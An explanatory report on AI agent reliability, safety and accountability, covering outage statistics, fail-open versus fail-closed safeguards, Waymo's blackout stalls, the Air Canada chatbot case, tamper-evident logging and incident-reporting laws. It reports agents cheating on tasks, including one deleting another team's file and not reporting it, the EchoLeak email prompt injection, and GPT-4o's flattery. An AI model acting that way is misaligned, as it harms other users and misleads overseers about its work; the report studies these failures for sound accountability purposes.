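That improvement depends heavily on independence. Suppose the two chains share something, such as a data centre or a network provider, and that this accounts for a tenth of each chain's downtime. If *u* is the share of time for which one chain is down and *b* is the fraction of that downtime with a shared cause, then both are down for about

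*bu* + ((1 − *b*)*u*)²

of the time. With *u* = 0.004 and *b* = 0.1, availability is about 99.96%.

| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime per year |
|---|---|---|
| One service | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Chain of four services | 99.6% | 35 hours |
| Two chains, independent failures | 99.998% | 8 minutes |
| Two chains, a tenth of failures shared | 99.96% | 3.6 hours |

If the two chains share a tenth of their failures, the pair's downtime is about 26 times as long as it would be if they failed independently. Almost all of that downtime comes from the shared cause, so adding a third chain with the same dependency would reduce it by only about 7 minutes a year. The shop would do better to find out what the chains have in common.

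Within a single chain, however, shared failures reduce downtime. If all four services always failed at the same time, the agent would be down for 9 hours a year instead of 35. A shop might therefore reasonably put everything its agent needs in one data centre, as long as the backup is somewhere else.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Outages at any one of them are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down at once.

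CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic recorded errors in several Claude models from about 13:23 UTC and that Grok's status page recorded failures from 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex from about 14:43 until 15:17, and that OpenAI later recorded a second period of errors. Anthropic blamed its errors on an "infrastructure issue" and said the effects had ended by 16:16.

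The Grok and Claude outages may have had the same cause. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic was a customer of the same group. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, had reported in June that Anthropic was renting a whole SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month. The two outages also began within about seven minutes of each other. However, Xinhua found no public confirmation that any of the three companies' outages had a common cause.

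There is less reason to link ChatGPT's outage to the others, since it started later and OpenAI gave a specific explanation. CircleID also reports that Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and the network company Cloudflare had announced no major incidents at the time. The outages could still share a dependency that no public status page covers. Some users also had trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google had not acknowledged any incident.

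The timing alone is weak evidence that the 3 September outages shared a cause. ChatGPT's routing error overlapped with Claude's outage for 34 minutes. If the two services failed independently at the rates their makers reported, and outages were spread evenly over the day, both would be down together for about 11 minutes a year, so this overlap equals roughly three years' worth. But heavy traffic and software changes can both cause failures, and both are more common during American working hours, so independent failures probably coincide more often than this calculation implies.

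The cause of the outages made little difference that morning to a business that had planned to switch providers if one failed. Ticong (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that changing models doesn't help much when several services fail together. The cause matters more for what the business does next. If Claude and Grok failed because they shared a data centre, each is a weaker backup for the other than it seems, and the business should look for a provider that runs elsewhere. If the overlap was a coincidence, its plan may still be sound.

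### Are outages becoming more common?

The network-testing company Ookla has tried to measure AI disruptions using Downdetector, its website where people report problems with online services. Ookla analysed American reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. They contained 3.72 million reported problems with six services, according to nocode.tech. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* lists the six as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the cloud platforms AWS and Azure.

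Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. The four AI products had a total of 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for most of the increase. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* lists 39 days for Claude, 7 for Gemini, 3 for Copilot and 2 for ChatGPT in the 2026 quarter.

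Claude's growth probably explains much of its figure. It received almost no reports in early 2025, and Ookla calculated each service's median over the whole period. Suppose a service has a median of 10 reports a day, which makes its threshold 100. If it ends the period with many times the users it started with, an ordinary day might bring 60 reports, and a minor problem that doubled them to 120 would count as a major disruption. The same problem a year earlier, when the service had far fewer users, would not have been counted.

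The figures also do not measure downtime. Claude had 39 disruption days in the 90-day quarter, but a day counts in full whether the problem lasted ten minutes or ten hours. nocode.tech notes that user reports measure neither uptime nor the length of an outage. Ookla's analysis is good evidence that many more people were running into problems with AI products and reporting them, but weaker evidence that the products had become less reliable for each user.

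### Failures that users can't see

User reports catch outages best, because outages are obvious to everyone affected. A customer who sees an error page knows that the refund agent is down, and the shop can measure how long the problem lasts. In a silent degradation, the agent keeps answering promptly but its answers get worse. Users have to infer the problem from the answers, as users of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code did when its quality fell.

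An outage is obvious the first time someone tries to use an agent, but a drop in accuracy is harder to detect because agents make mistakes even when nothing has changed. Suppose a refund agent's accuracy drops overnight from 90% to 80%. A customer who is wrongly refused the next day learns very little about whether the agent has got worse, since wrong decisions are only twice as common as before. The shop sees many more claims, but it would have to check roughly 80 of them for about a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop, with a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm.

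Ordinary uptime figures don't capture this kind of failure, because a monitor that only checks whether the agent responds will record it as fully available. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating reliability tests at regular intervals to catch silent degradation, because an agent can get worse as the software and data around it change, even if nobody alters the agent.

An outage in one component can also cause a silent error in another. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research agent that treats a failed web search as proof that there was nothing to find. If the order database timed out, a refund agent could make the same mistake and tell a customer that her order did not exist. Most of the agents the researchers tested handled faults like this well, but if the refund agent did not, the customer would see a polite refusal instead of an error page and might never learn that anything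 had broken.

Backups carry a similar risk. If the shop's software switches to a cheaper, less accurate model whenever the main one is down, its uptime figures will improve, but some customers will get wrong decisions when they would otherwise have been asked to try again later. Whether that is better depends on the request. A slightly worse answer about opening hours is usually better than none, but a customer seeking a £2,000 refund might prefer to wait.

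## Safety, and how protecting it can stop the service

Whether a shop should keep its refund agent running when something is wrong depends on how often the agent would do harm and how bad the harm would be. Engineers commonly multiply the probability of harm by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues do this in their safety score, which they report separately from reliability.

They have an AI model read the record of each task and look for broken rules. "Compliance" is the share of tasks in which it finds none. If a task contains violations, the team takes the worst one and gives it a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. The "harm score" is 1 minus the average of these weights, so a higher score means milder harm. The safety score is then:

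safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The first bracket is the probability of a violation, and the second is its average severity.

Suppose one refund agent breaks a rule in 1% of claims, and every violation causes the worst kind of harm, such as emailing a customer's home address to a stranger. Its compliance is 0.99 and its harm score is 0, so its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. A second agent breaks a rule in 4% of claims, but only by refunding a few pence too much. Its compliance is 0.96 and its harm score is 0.75, so its safety score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99.

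Most shops would much prefer the second agent. The two scores match because the scale counts the worst harm as only four times as bad as the mildest. If a leaked address costs the shop £500 and an overpayment costs 5p, the first agent's violations cost £500 per hundred claims and the second's cost 20p. A wider scale would give the agents different scores, but someone would have to decide how many overpayments are as bad as one leaked address. The team also reports compliance and harm separately, so a shop can see the difference without making that decision.

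Averaging safety into the reliability score would hide even more. The most reliable agent's three other scores average 0.87. Adding a safety score of 0.99 would raise that average to 0.90, even if the missing 0.01 came from catastrophic harm. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere cannot offset unsafe behavior.

### How often agents break the rules

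On the airline customer-service benchmark, the team checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, got amounts of money wrong, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of following the airline's policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and severe violations were rare.

A test of 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each) can't establish that severe violations are rare enough. Even if an agent had no severe violations in any run, and the runs were independent, its true rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

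The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a newer test of a related kind of rule-breaking, in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the 20 models.

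In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The run would have passed a test that measured only free space.

These rates measure how often agents cheat, but not how much damage the cheating does. If Claude Fable 5.2 broke rules in 4.1% of refund claims, its safety score could be anywhere from 0.959 to 0.990, depending on how severe the violations were. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 has the same average of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Small differences between the best models may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between them and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for that.

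### When a safeguard breaks

A shop can make harm less likely by adding safeguards, but then it has to decide what happens when a safeguard breaks. Suppose the refund agent uses a separate service to check each customer's identity, and this service goes down. The agent could fail closed, which means it stops paying refunds until the check works again, or fail open, which means it keeps paying without the check. The shop could also choose a reduced service, where the agent pays refunds under £50 and holds larger ones.

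To compare the costs, suppose the shop gets 10,000 claims a month, 50 of them from impostors, and the identity check catches 90% of the impostors. The check is down 1% of the time, which affects about 100 claims a month, 70 of them for less than £50.

| Response to a broken check | Claims delayed per month | Extra impostors paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | 100 | None |
| Fail open | None | About one every two months |
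| Pay only claims under £50 | 30 | Fewer than when failing open, and less than £50 each |

If impostors don't know when the check is down, failing open looks quite attractive on these numbers, since the shop spares 100 customers a delay each month and rarely pays an extra impostor. But impostors who can find out, or who can break the check themselves by flooding it with requests, will make their claims while it is down. If the shop fails closed instead, anyone who can break the check can also stop the shop from paying refunds.

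Whether a safeguard should fail closed or fail open also depends on what it protects. A filter that stops the agent from revealing home addresses should probably fail closed, because nobody can take back an address once a stranger has it. A filter for impolite wording can probably fail open.

A reduced service has drawbacks, though it often looks like the best of both. Someone has to deal with the claims it holds. It also runs for only a few hours a month, so a fault can go unnoticed until the shop needs the service.

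Stopping one part of a system doesn't necessarily stop the rest. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, the content filter stopped the coordinating agent but not the software around it.

### When a safeguard is unsure

A safeguard that is working properly can still give an uncertain result for a particular claim, and this happens much more often than a breakdown. A guardrail is a check that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions. Developers have to decide how suspicious something must be before the guardrail blocks it.

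Suppose 50 of the shop's 10,000 claims are dangerous. On a loose setting, the guardrail blocks 40 of them, along with 50 harmless claims. On a strict setting, it blocks 48 dangerous claims and 500 harmless ones. The strict setting therefore stops 8 more dangerous claims but blocks 450 more harmless ones, or about 56 for each dangerous claim stopped. It is worth using only if letting one dangerous claim through is worse than turning away 56 honest customers. That probably isn't true when the harm is a loss of a few pounds, but it might be when an address is leaked.

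The shop is trading off residual risk (the harm that still gets through) against usefulness (what the agent can do) and usability (how much time and effort it takes to use). It could reduce risk by banning refunds over £500, which would make the agent less useful. Or it could ask every customer to enter a code sent by text message, which would leave the agent just as useful but make it more tedious to use.

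Each guardrail the shop adds can block more harmless claims. If five checks each wrongly block 1% of harmless claims, and their errors are independent, together they block about 4.9%. Risk may also fall less than the shop hopes, because staff who find the checks tiresome may look for ways around them.

One reply is that the shop should often let doubtful claims through and correct mistakes afterwards. For example, the agent could accept a claim but hold the payment for a day, so that a clerk has time to examine anything unusual and cancel it. In the safety score, blocking claims lowers the likelihood of a violation, while recovery lowers its severity. Halving either the likelihood or the severity reduces expected harm by the same amount, but with recovery, honest customers wait a day for their money instead of being turned away.

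This works only if someone notices the problem in time and can undo it. A sensible rule for the refund agent would therefore be to block irreversible actions in uncertain cases, but allow reversible ones and monitor them closely.

### Systems with no safe stop

Failing closed protects people only if stopping is safe. A pilot whose instruments disagree can't stop in mid-air to wait for an engineer. Even a refund agent can leave a customer without her shoes or her money if it stops after she has returned the shoes but before it has paid her.

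The engineering standard for automated driving calls the stable state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Smith argues that this condition needs a minimum standard. Smith doubts that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, belongs in the category of cars that can handle such situations themselves. It would arguably fit better in the category below, for cars that need a human ready to take over.

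A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel may rely on a remote assistant in an office. It can stop safely only if an assistant is free to answer or the car has already found somewhere harmless to wait.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions, some of them in the middle, with their hazard lights flashing.

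Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution and that they had worked well in smaller outages.

Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a timeline of what happened next. Its cars met dark signals from about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and the remote assistants took longer to answer. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

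Each car's request for help was reasonable, because a wrong decision at a dark junction could cause a serious crash. But the blackout led many cars to request help at the same time and for the same reason. A team of assistants can serve a large fleet cheaply if cars need help at different times, just as backups can keep a service running if they fail at different times.

Suppose remote assistants can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars normally send 30, so nobody waits long. A blackout then raises demand to 60 a minute. The queue grows by 20 requests a minute, and after half an hour 600 are waiting. A new request will take 600/40 = 15 minutes to reach the front. If demand then returns to 30 a minute, the assistants can reduce the queue by only 10 a minute, so they need another hour to clear it.

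The example assumes a very large fleet. A waiting car sends no new requests, so in a smaller fleet the queue would stop growing once most cars were waiting. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm.

Cars that block one another can make the delays worse. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were stuck behind other robotaxis. If an assistant answers the car at the back first, that car still can't move. Before Waymo published its account, Smith speculated that a poor system for sorting requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone would.

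### Measuring the damage

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help, though Waymo disputes that help was always necessary. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it. Not all the stops were at dark signals, but even if they had been, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings.

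The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the harm they cause, because a robotaxi that waits for three minutes on an empty street adds as much to Waymo's total as one that blocks an ambulance. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that met a disabled Waymo on its way to a call and arrived 40 minutes late. In another case, a stopped Waymo held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

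SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the blackout, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Emergency calls rose by only about 40% and calls to the fire department by 58%, so a generally busier day doesn't easily explain the sevenfold increase in reports about driverless cars. However, SFMTA thinks its staff left many incidents unrecorded and accepts that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

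The surge in requests doesn't explain everything. When firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge began, they had to move a Waymo that was in the way.

Suspending the service also didn't clear Waymo's stopped cars from the streets at once. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The cars were still on the road, and those returning to a depot presumably had to cross dark junctions too.

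Waymo's hotline for emergency workers is supposed to help them deal with a stuck car, but it was also overwhelmed when many cars got stuck. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had also slowed answers on the hotline.

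Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, blamed the stalls on Waymo's management of its operations rather than the cars' software, Fortune reported. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that cars which stop when unsure can overwhelm the staff meant to help them. "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Koopman said.

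Koopman's criticism fits the evidence fairly well, because Waymo had designed the cars to stop and ask for help. But management is hard to separate from software here. Waymo kept a rule that suited a small fleet after the fleet had grown, and it had to change the cars' software to fix this.

### What changed afterwards

Waymo introduced an alert to warn staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the invented example, an alert after five minutes would come when 100 requests were waiting and the wait for a new one was two and a half minutes. Staff could then act before the wait reached 15 minutes.

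Waymo can also now mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there request confirmation at dark traffic lights less often. If this cut the requests in the example by a third, from 60 to 40 a minute, the queue would not grow. The change also moves the cars part of the way from failing closed towards carrying on without the safeguard. The added risk depends on how often the remote assistants used to prevent a mistake. If they almost always told the car to go, the checks considerably reduced availability while adding very little safety.

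A fix designed for dark traffic lights may not help in other emergencies, such as an earthquake that blocks roads and leaves thousands of cars unable to determine how to proceed. SFMTA therefore asked the state to require each company to have an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and to test it in exercises with local agencies. It also wanted data on where cars stopped and for how long. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had.

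California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars alongside the utilities regulator, adopted new rules in April 2026 (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. Local officials can declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. Companies must also report when cars get stuck, and the department can limit fleet size.

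These rules address much of what went wrong in the blackout, but it is unclear how much the blackout influenced them. The department didn't mention the blackout when announcing the rules, which followed a long public consultation and partly implement a separate state law. The rules don't guarantee that a car can move. In another blackout, a car waiting for confirmation might be ordered to leave but be unable to move until an assistant replied.

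Waymo's cars were involved in gridlock again during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked the state for new standards for major events and emergencies. The utilities regulator still allowed Waymo to expand in August to more of the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas, and to Sacramento and San Diego, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026).

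In November, the state ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways for an unrelated reason, problems in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Later that month, Waymo itself decided to pause rides in the San Francisco Bay Area before storms arrived, ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Passengers lost their rides, as they had in the blackout, but this time Waymo could get its cars off the road beforehand.

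## Accountability through records, reports and assigned responsibility

Much of what the public knows about Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout comes from Waymo's own timeline and from city staff, who think they left many incidents unrecorded. Gaps like these make it harder to hold anyone to account. Getting from a bad decision to a remedy can take five steps, and each can fail. Suppose a refund agent wrongly refuses to pay a customer for a coat:

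1. The agent records what it did. This fails if the log contains the refusal but not the policy document the agent consulted.
2. The shop keeps the record intact. This fails if the shop deletes its logs after 30 days and the customer complains after 40, or if a manager can quietly edit them.
3. Someone reconstructs the cause. This fails if nobody can tell which of several software updates made the agent retrieve an old policy.
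4. Someone takes responsibility. This fails if the shop blames the company that sold it the agent, and that company blames the maker of the underlying model.
5. The responsible party puts things right. This fails if it refuses to pay and nobody can compel it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The dispute over Air Canada's chatbot was mainly about the fourth step, but records mattered too. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes how Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers in November 2022. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt took a screenshot, bought two flights and applied for a partial refund within a week.

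The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was on its website, but Rivers said the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of the site against another. He called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for itself "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

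Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never supplied, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 a flight.

Moffatt emailed the screenshot to the airline 86 days after the chat. If the only record had been a log that Air Canada deleted after 30 days, his claim would have been much harder to prove.

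The tribunal decided who should pay without establishing why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. A company can therefore compensate a customer without fixing the fault, although an Air Canada employee did tell Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The decision also has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court.

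### What an agent's records must contain

Moffatt could photograph the chatbot's answer, but agents also act where customers can't see them. If a refund agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the customer has no record of it. Guidance on managing agents therefore increasingly calls for auditability, while an agent is running and afterwards.

Several companies may have to cooperate to achieve this. The agent's developer has to build the logging, and the shop has to configure and protect it. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent.

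Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Moffatt's case suggests that this is a little too strong, since a customer's own evidence can sometimes fill the gap. It is more convincing for actions that only the system could have recorded. They divide auditability into five dimensions:

- Action recoverability is whether an auditor can find out what the agent did. A log that records a database search but not what the agent searched for or found covers the action without making it recoverable.
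- Lifecycle coverage is whether the record includes the context, such as retries and approvals. An agent might send an email only after a safeguard blocked its first draft. Without a record of the first attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected the problem or got around the safeguard.
- Policy checkability is whether an auditor can determine mechanically if the agent followed a rule.
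- Responsibility attribution is whether the record links an action to everyone and everything involved, from the user who made the request to the outside service that carried it out.
- Evidence integrity is how well the record resists tampering. The weakest logs are freely editable. Stronger ones allow only additions, link their entries together, or carry digital signatures that outsiders can verify.

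A missing field in a log can make a rule impossible to check. Suppose a clerk must approve every refund over £500, but the agent's log contains only the amount and time of each refund, not the approvals. The shop can't tell from this log whether the agent broke the rule, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues count this as a third result, "undecidable", alongside compliance and violation.

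Their method covers only rules that a computer can check. It doesn't cover a ban on revealing anything that could identify a customer, though a shop might care about that rule most. They also don't say how high an agent should score on each dimension to count as auditable.

### How practical are auditable agents?

Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence. The first is a scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a software tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The team infers from these security findings that the projects are unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not test the records.

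The second comes from Aegis, a program that checks each action before an agent takes it and writes a signed record. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is tiny compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless actions. If a refund agent took five actions per claim and the errors were independent, Aegis would interrupt about 6% of harmless claims. A shop that only wanted logs could avoid these interruptions, because they come from blocking actions rather than recording them.

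The third concerns what auditors can do when logs are missing. Its method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the right key can tell which agent wrote which part of a text. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it got only 22% to 24% of attributions right, compared with at most 4% for the alternatives. That accuracy might give an investigator a lead, but it would be a poor basis for blaming anyone. The method also can't show whether an agent followed a rule, and the developer has to install it before anything goes wrong.

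All three studies used tools built by members of the same team, and none audited a working system from start to finish. They provide good evidence that detailed logging is technically feasible, but less evidence about how well commercial agents are logged today.

### What investigators need

Even a perfect record of an agent's actions may not show why it took them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what information investigators need to find the cause of an incident. It distinguishes information that belongs in an incident report from more sensitive material that companies should keep and provide on request.

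| Type of information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details, a history of changes, and secure access for rerunning the incident |
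| Tool information | Which tools the agent had, their versions and what they allowed it to do | Each attempted action, what the tool returned, any errors, and the tool's state before and after |

In 2025, researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These causes call for different remedies, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the fix was adequate.

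Researchers disagree about whether to log a model's written reasoning. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have it, because it can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, leave it out of their logging system. They object that it varies between models and versions and raises privacy concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. Ezell and colleagues concede that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. It is therefore more useful for suggesting causes than for proving them.

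### A log that exposes tampering

An investigator also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. One way to make changes detectable is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same code. Each entry in the chain includes the code of the entry before it. Here is a chain with three entries, using invented four-character codes (real ones are much longer):

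| Entry | Content | Code of previous entry | Code of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent retrieves the 30-day policy | None | 4f1a |
| 2 | Agent refuses the refund | 4f1a | 9c07 |
| 3 | Customer appeals | 9c07 | e2b5 |

Suppose a manager later changes "30-day" to "60-day" in entry 1 to hide the mistake. The code of entry 1 becomes, say, 83d2, but entry 2 still contains the old code, 4f1a. Anyone who recalculates the codes will notice the mismatch. If the manager corrects entry 2 to match, the code of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 3.

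The last entry in a hash chain is less secure because no later entry contains its code. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the edit and the deletion of the final event. Bindschaedler and colleagues were able to detect these too by also storing a combined code for each batch of 100 events.

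A manager who controls the whole log could still rewrite an entry and recalculate every code after it. To catch this, someone else needs an earlier copy of the codes. Bindschaedler and colleagues published theirs on a public blockchain, which let them detect every substitute log they tried. They estimate this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, so a shop with 10,000 claims a month and 20 events per claim would pay less than $5 a month. An auditor that both sides trust could hold the codes instead.

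A tamper-evident log can't prove that it is complete. If a shop's AI agent pays a refund through a connection that bypasses the recorder, the log will show no gap, because the payment was never in it. To find the missing payment, the shop would need to compare the log with an outside source, such as its bank statement.

The log also can't prove that its entries are true. An attacker who takes over the computer can write false entries from then on, and the chain will preserve them. It will preserve mistakes too. When Wang and colleagues' agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", a hash chain would have preserved the agent's false premise that it had contacted the real Alex Turner.

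### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues note, does not require them to make the records tamper-evident. Lawmakers postponed the logging requirement in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices.

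Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents to a national authority. Investigations and corrective measures follow, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Draft guidance described by AI CERTs sets deadlines of two days for a widespread infringement or harm to critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious incidents.

This reporting duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's start dates, doesn't list it among the postponed provisions. However, the duty covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty under the Act to report serious incidents.

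American state laws focus on "frontier" developers, who train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

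New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services (Cybersecurity Law Report, *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*). If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

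Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require such audits.

These reports may not explain much. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's reporting form must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. That is far less than Ezell and colleagues recommend, and many reports will be due before anyone knows the cause. A quick report can still alert officials, who can then ask for more information.

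The shop's refund agent probably falls outside all these duties, because refunds aren't among the high-risk areas listed above and the shop hasn't trained a frontier model. If the agent misled a customer, the customer would have to rely on ordinary law, as Moffatt did.

### How weak records lead to repeated failures

Poor records make an AI system less reliable because staff can't remove a fault until they find it. For example, the refund agent needs an 8-hour repair after every 160 hours of running. If staff spend six hours of each repair looking for the cause, and better logs cut this to one, availability rises from 95.2% to 98.2%. Staff could save more time by restarting the agent without finding the cause, but the same fault could stop it again.

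Logs must also be easy to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent records, then searched for a safeguard's check on a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of their structured log returned only the relevant one. They chose the searches themselves, so structured logs might help other investigators less.

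Without good records, people may also fix the wrong thing. The misleading records in Wang and colleagues' study led people to blame agents that had not caused the failure. Rerunning the task may not show which agent did, because an agent can take its actions in a different order each time.

Public databases of AI incidents, which rely largely on news stories and voluntary reports, have the same problem. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle. It braked unexpectedly in one and misidentified a stop sign in the other, but a database without those details could list both under the same technical cause. Engineers who relied on it might fix one fault and assume they had fixed both.

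Good records don't guarantee that a developer can explain a failure. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company had full access to its own system but could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem.

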